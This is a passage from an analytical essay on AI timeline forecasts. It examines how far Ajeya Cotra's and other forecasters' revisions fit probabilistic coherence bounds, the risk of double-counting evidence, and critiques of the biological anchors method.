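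The AI Futures Project's own comparisons with *AI 2027* show a similar gap. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. But as Second Thoughts points out, that figure mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Uplift, the measure closest to the automation of research, was only 17% of the predicted level, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. A reply to the criticism noted that the revenue of leading AI companies had since overtaken the prediction, which suggests that customers, at least, find the models useful for real work.

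A broader group of experts expects AGI much later. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) at 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so an automated coder could exist years earlier without contradicting these forecasts. The respondents answered before METR's report on Anthropic. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, though this evidence is weaker if benchmark gains don't carry over to real work.

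## Whether the revisions were well made

Within two years, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI ten years earlier. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, so a revision this large doesn't prove that she made a mistake. But probability theory does limit how often large revisions should happen.

### How far a coherent forecaster should expect to move

According to the theorem behind the dispute over GPT-4.5, a coherent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. This is true over any length of time. A forecaster who gives an event 15% today but expects to give it 25% next year already has reason to give it 25%, and should revise now.

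In 2020 Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, and in 2022 she gave it 35%. Let q be the chance that a coherent forecaster who starts at 15% ever reaches 35% or more, and suppose they stop revising when they do. The average of their final probabilities must still be 15%. The cases that reach 35% contribute at least 0.35q to that average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero, so

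$$0.35\,q \le 0.15 \quad\text{and}\quad q \le \frac{15}{35} \approx 43\%$$

The chance can't be below 15% either, because the probability must rise to 100% if transformative AI arrives by 2036. A revision of this size should therefore happen between 15% and 43% of the time, so one such revision doesn't prove an error. Cotra's change for 2050, from 50% to 60%, is even less surprising, because the upper limit for that change is 83%.

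The path of a forecaster's revisions can reveal more than their total size. Suppose a forecaster revises by 2.5 percentage points at a time and is equally likely to go up or down. Starting from 15%, they have about a 43% chance of reaching 35% before they reach zero, but they will almost always zigzag on the way. The chance of going straight up in eight steps is 1 in 256. A forecaster who climbs that steadily has probably been revising too little each time. Cotra called her changes between 2020 and 2022 fairly gradual, but she also said her numbers bounced around from day to day, and she published only the endpoints.

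A run of small revisions in one direction is normal when a forecaster is waiting for something to happen. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in the next ten years, spread evenly, and five years pass without it, the chance that it happens in the remaining five is 11%. The forecaster will have lowered the estimate every year, and at the outset there was a 90% chance of that. A run suggests a mistake only if revisions in the other direction would have been about as large.

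The rule doesn't apply to median dates. Suppose a forecaster gives 45% to transformative AI arriving in 2030 and 55% to 2060, and will soon learn which is right. Their median is 2060. It has a 45% chance of moving thirty years earlier and no chance of moving later, yet the forecaster is coherent. Medians that keep moving earlier are therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than rising probabilities for the same event by the same date.

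The rule also assumes that the forecaster has already thought everything through, which nobody has. Most of Cotra's reasons for revising her estimate in 2022 came from further thought about what a transformative model would have to do. Forecasters can't know in advance what they will think of, but if they expect more thought to move the date earlier, they should move it earlier now.

### Pressures on the forecaster

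In her 2022 revision, Cotra named several biases that might have affected it. She considered an incentive to update sluggishly the most important reason to suspect that she had not moved far enough. A bigger change would make people think less of her earlier judgement, and keeping some of her original view might earn her the most credit if it turned out to be right.

Updating too slowly produces the kind of run that the rule forbids. If the evidence supports 35% and a forecaster at 15% closes half of the remaining gap each year, their next three forecasts will be 25%, 30% and 32.5%. After the first revision, anyone who knows their habit can predict the next one.

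Cotra also described pressure towards earlier dates. Most of her friends and colleagues had accepted short timelines at a gut level, which for many of them helped to justify staking their careers on the risks of AI. She constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, although almost everyone else, including economists and machine learning researchers, would probably have told her the opposite. She admitted that she was less curious about their objections than she should have been and spent far more time picturing fast progress than slow progress.

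Cotra has since looked for people who disagree with her. In *It's Crunch Time*, an early 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, the interviewer Rob Wiblin says that she made this part of her mission. One result is *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk with the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI systems could keep themselves running without people. Cotra thinks such systems will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, and he gives less than a 10% chance that they will exist within twenty. He learned from reporting on self-driving cars and sidewalk robots that practical barriers and the need for capital make physical technology slower than people expect.

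### Cotra's forecasts since 2022

Most of Cotra's later forecasts concern other milestones, some of them easier to reach than transformative AI.

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2036, 50% by about 2050 |
| 2022 | Transformative AI | 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 |
| 2023 | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | 50% by about 2036 |
| January 2026 | The leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace | 10% by the end of 2026 |
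| February 2026 | AI does every remote task better than the best human expert | Probably in the early 2030s |
| Later in 2026 | Losing its AI would slow AI research more than losing its people | Roughly four years away |

Cotra calls the last of these milestones parity. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she places it between adequacy, when AI could make at least some progress in a field without any people, and supremacy, when people only get in the way. She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. She warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median wait. The rows of the table therefore aren't successive revisions of a single estimate.

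Her forecast in Asterisk can be roughly compared with her 2020 forecast. AI that can sustain itself without people would almost certainly be transformative, so if we count her ten years from 2026, she now gives transformative AI a more than 50% chance of arriving by 2036. A coherent forecaster who starts at 15% has up to a 30% chance of ever reaching 50%, so even this change doesn't prove she made a mistake.

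Short-range forecasts are a better test because we can compare them with what happened. In December 2024 Cotra answered a survey about the coming year and finished third out of more than 400 participants, according to The Cognitive Revolution. When she reviewed her answers on Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated revenue. She had expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion. She suspected that the survey's starting figure was too low. A friend calculated that it should have been $6.4 billion, in which case her growth rate would have given about $24 billion. In 2023 she had worried that she was overestimating how quickly AI would become economically useful, so she may have overcorrected.

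Her forecast of METR's 50% time horizon for the end of 2026 went wrong much faster. In January, when the record was just under five hours, her median was 24 hours and she gave about a 20% chance to more than 40. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Her probability for more than 40 hours had therefore risen from about 20% to at least 50%, and a coherent forecaster who starts at 20% has at most a 40% chance of ever reaching 50%. The limit would be much lower for the same rise in her probability for more than 100 hours. She published no January figure for that outcome, but if it was 5%, the limit would be 10%.

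She could have anticipated some of this. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, which she raised to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering) that the horizon doubled about every three and a half months in 2025. At that rate it would have passed 60 hours by December 2026. Cotra gave the 2025 rate very little weight compared with the older trend, although one year is a short record.

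She did better on ten concrete tasks. In January she gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the first group and one of the second. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her scores as of mid-August. AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they could probably make a simple visual novel. She was unsure whether they could plan a child's birthday party, and found no good example of a coherent four-minute film. Among the harder tasks, they were still far from being able to plan a wedding. The only one they had arguably done was to write a paper for a top mathematics journal. They had settled more than a dozen open questions, but might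 not be able to write up the results well enough.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She did not think this required her to raise her 10% chance that AI would take over AI research by the end of the year. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Keeping the 10% in mid-August would still have been a revision, because with less of the year left it would have implied a chance of more than 2% a month, up from a little under 1% a month in mid-January.

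### Forecasters who share evidence

Cotra, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo all revised their expectations of AI progress upward in early 2026. Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. If three coherent forecasters were each equally likely to revise up or down and used separate evidence, all three would revise upward one time in eight. If they used the same evidence, all three would do so half the time.

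The second case is closer to what happened. All three relied on METR's time horizons and were impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. They also discuss one another's work. In its criticism of Anthropic's forecast, Redwood Research thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion. Their revisions mostly reflect one set of results, so they are not three separate signs of a bias towards late dates or three separate reasons to expect AI soon.

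Greenblatt had some evidence of his own. He had AI agents work with little supervision on two software projects that would take a person between 3 and 30 years, and judged that they completed between 3 and 12 months of useful work, though their code was poor. On a research task where good ideas mattered more, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he had expected the time horizon to be about four times METR's figure, and now thinks it is about twenty times that figure.

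Some forecasts have moved later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* reports that Lifland's median for AI that outperforms the best human experts moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 and to 2035 that November. He had found errors in his group's model and accounted for evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down, and a new version of the model then gave later dates. When the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again in April 2026, it reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still, and the group made a larger move in the same direction in November 2026 because of METR's report on Anthropic. Three moves towards earlier dates in 2026 are not very surprising, especially for medians.

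Forecasts based on the brain's computation have also moved later. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

### Counting the same result twice

A forecaster can also revise too far by using one result to change two parts of a model. Suppose a forecaster puts the threshold at 1e32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and estimates that a new model has an effective compute of 1e27, but the model turns out to be as good as they expected a model with 1e28 to be. Algorithms may be ten times better than they thought, which puts the model at 1e28 and leaves four orders of magnitude to the threshold. Or every level of ability may take ten times less compute than they thought, which leaves the model at 1e27 but lowers the threshold to 1e31, so the gap is still four orders. Making both changes would count the result twice and shrink the gap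 to three.

A forecaster who makes both changes has three orders of magnitude left, although the model was only one order better than expected. If effective compute grows 2.5x a year, the extra order makes the forecast date about two and a half years too early. The forecaster can avoid this error by dividing the surprise between the two explanations, or by estimating algorithmic progress from separate evidence, such as experiments that compare old and new methods on small models.

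Kokotajlo may have made this mistake when he used Claude Opus 4.6 to change both his trend and his requirement. Cotra risked a related mistake in her 2022 revision. She lowered the target to AI that can automate AI research (her first reason) and allowed for AI speeding up that research along the way (her fourth). A forecaster can do both, but must then count only the help that AI gives before it reaches the target, because the much larger speed-up from full automation comes afterwards.

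One result can still properly change two estimates if both follow from the same conclusion. Greenblatt argues that if AI is already more useful for research than he thought, it is closer to automating research and is also making progress faster in the meantime. But he lists four ways in which the success of AI on easily checked tasks shortens his forecast:

- AI is more capable in general than he had thought.
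- Time horizons can grow faster than exponentially.
- AI may speed up AI research.
- Better software around the models would bring out more of their ability.

Each is plausible, but they rest largely on the same demonstrations, so revising separately for each could overstate the evidence. A forecaster using Bayes' rule counts the demonstrations only once, by estimating how likely they were under each possible date.

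### Verdicts on the biological anchors

Scott Alexander concludes on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra's framework held up and that most of the error came from one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. He thinks the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same date. He couldn't tell whether that reflects a good method or good luck.

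Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to the way Cotra had entered her inputs. She gave the threshold a very wide distribution but used single fixed values for algorithmic progress and the falling price of computation, which he thought made the model overconfident. A rough calculation supports him. Cotra gave transformative AI 10% by about 2032, so perhaps 8% by 2030. If effective compute grows as fast as Epoch AI later measured, it reaches the middle of her distribution around 2030, which makes the probability about 50%. If she had allowed even a one-in-four chance of such fast growth, her forecast for 2030 would have been

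$$0.75 \times 8\% + 0.25 \times 50\% = 18.5\%$$

A coherent forecaster who starts at a probability of 8% has at most a 16% chance of ever reaching 50%, and one who starts at 18.5% has at most a 37% chance. By treating growth as known, Cotra made a large revision look much less likely than it was. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed at the time that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two inputs, though he mainly criticized the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper.

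Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method. In Alexander's summary, Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a breakthrough that could not be represented as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, much as no amount of money could have built an aeroplane in 1900. He also argued that 2050 was too late in either case, because if deep learning took that long, researchers would probably find something better first. Alexander thinks no such breakthrough has happened but that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date.

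A critic who answered Alexander in February 2026 thought he had been too lenient with Cotra. Multiplying several guesses gives a good rough estimate if each guess is off by about a factor of two. The errors partly cancel, so five such guesses usually give an answer within a factor of five or so. The method fails if one of the guesses has nothing to do with the answer. The critic's example was the evolution anchor, in which more than 90% of the computation takes place in tiny worms. How much these worms compute has no bearing on how humans evolved, so the critic saw the anchor as a sign that Cotra's way of finding hypotheses was unreliable. If so, the extreme anchors cancelling out is no reason to trust the ones in the middle.

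Karnofsky defended the biological anchors as a source of bounds rather than a date. This partly answers the complaint about worms, because overcounting computation raises an upper bound but doesn't make it false. On this reading, the report supports the claim that transformative AI is likely this century but gives little reason to choose 2050 over 2035. But Cotra went further, giving the evolution anchor a 10% weight as an estimate of the threshold itself and publishing a median date.

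The critic also argued that reasoning models were the kind of shift Yudkowsky had predicted, since they brought rapid progress without the usual growth in training compute. A commenter replied that these models had provided about two years of progress almost for free but could not replace larger training runs, because letting a model reason for longer soon costs more than hiring a person. I find the commenter more convincing, because Ho and Berg could express the gain from reasoning as roughly a tenfold increase in training compute, so the gain fits Cotra's framework even if she did not foresee it.

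Transformative AI has not arrived, so it is too early to declare, as the critic did, that Yudkowsky was right and Cotra wrong about the date. The case against 2050 so far consists of measured growth in effective compute, recent results, and the forecasts of people who have mostly seen the same results.

Another forecaster put different inputs into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. A sceptic asked what the method contributes if it can produce 2030 as easily as 2050, and suspected that people choose a date by intuition and then look for inputs to match. The forecaster denied doing this and said that working through the model had changed their intuition.

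One reader of the dispute thought nobody should publish an estimate that needs so many caveats. In 2015 this reader had to forecast the market for carbon-fibre car parts ten years ahead and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. The reader explained this in the report and gave a flowchart of possible developments instead of a number. Cotra could have done the same and avoided publishing a date that now looks too late, but Crox and Alexander could trace the problem to algorithmic progress only because she had written down a value for it.
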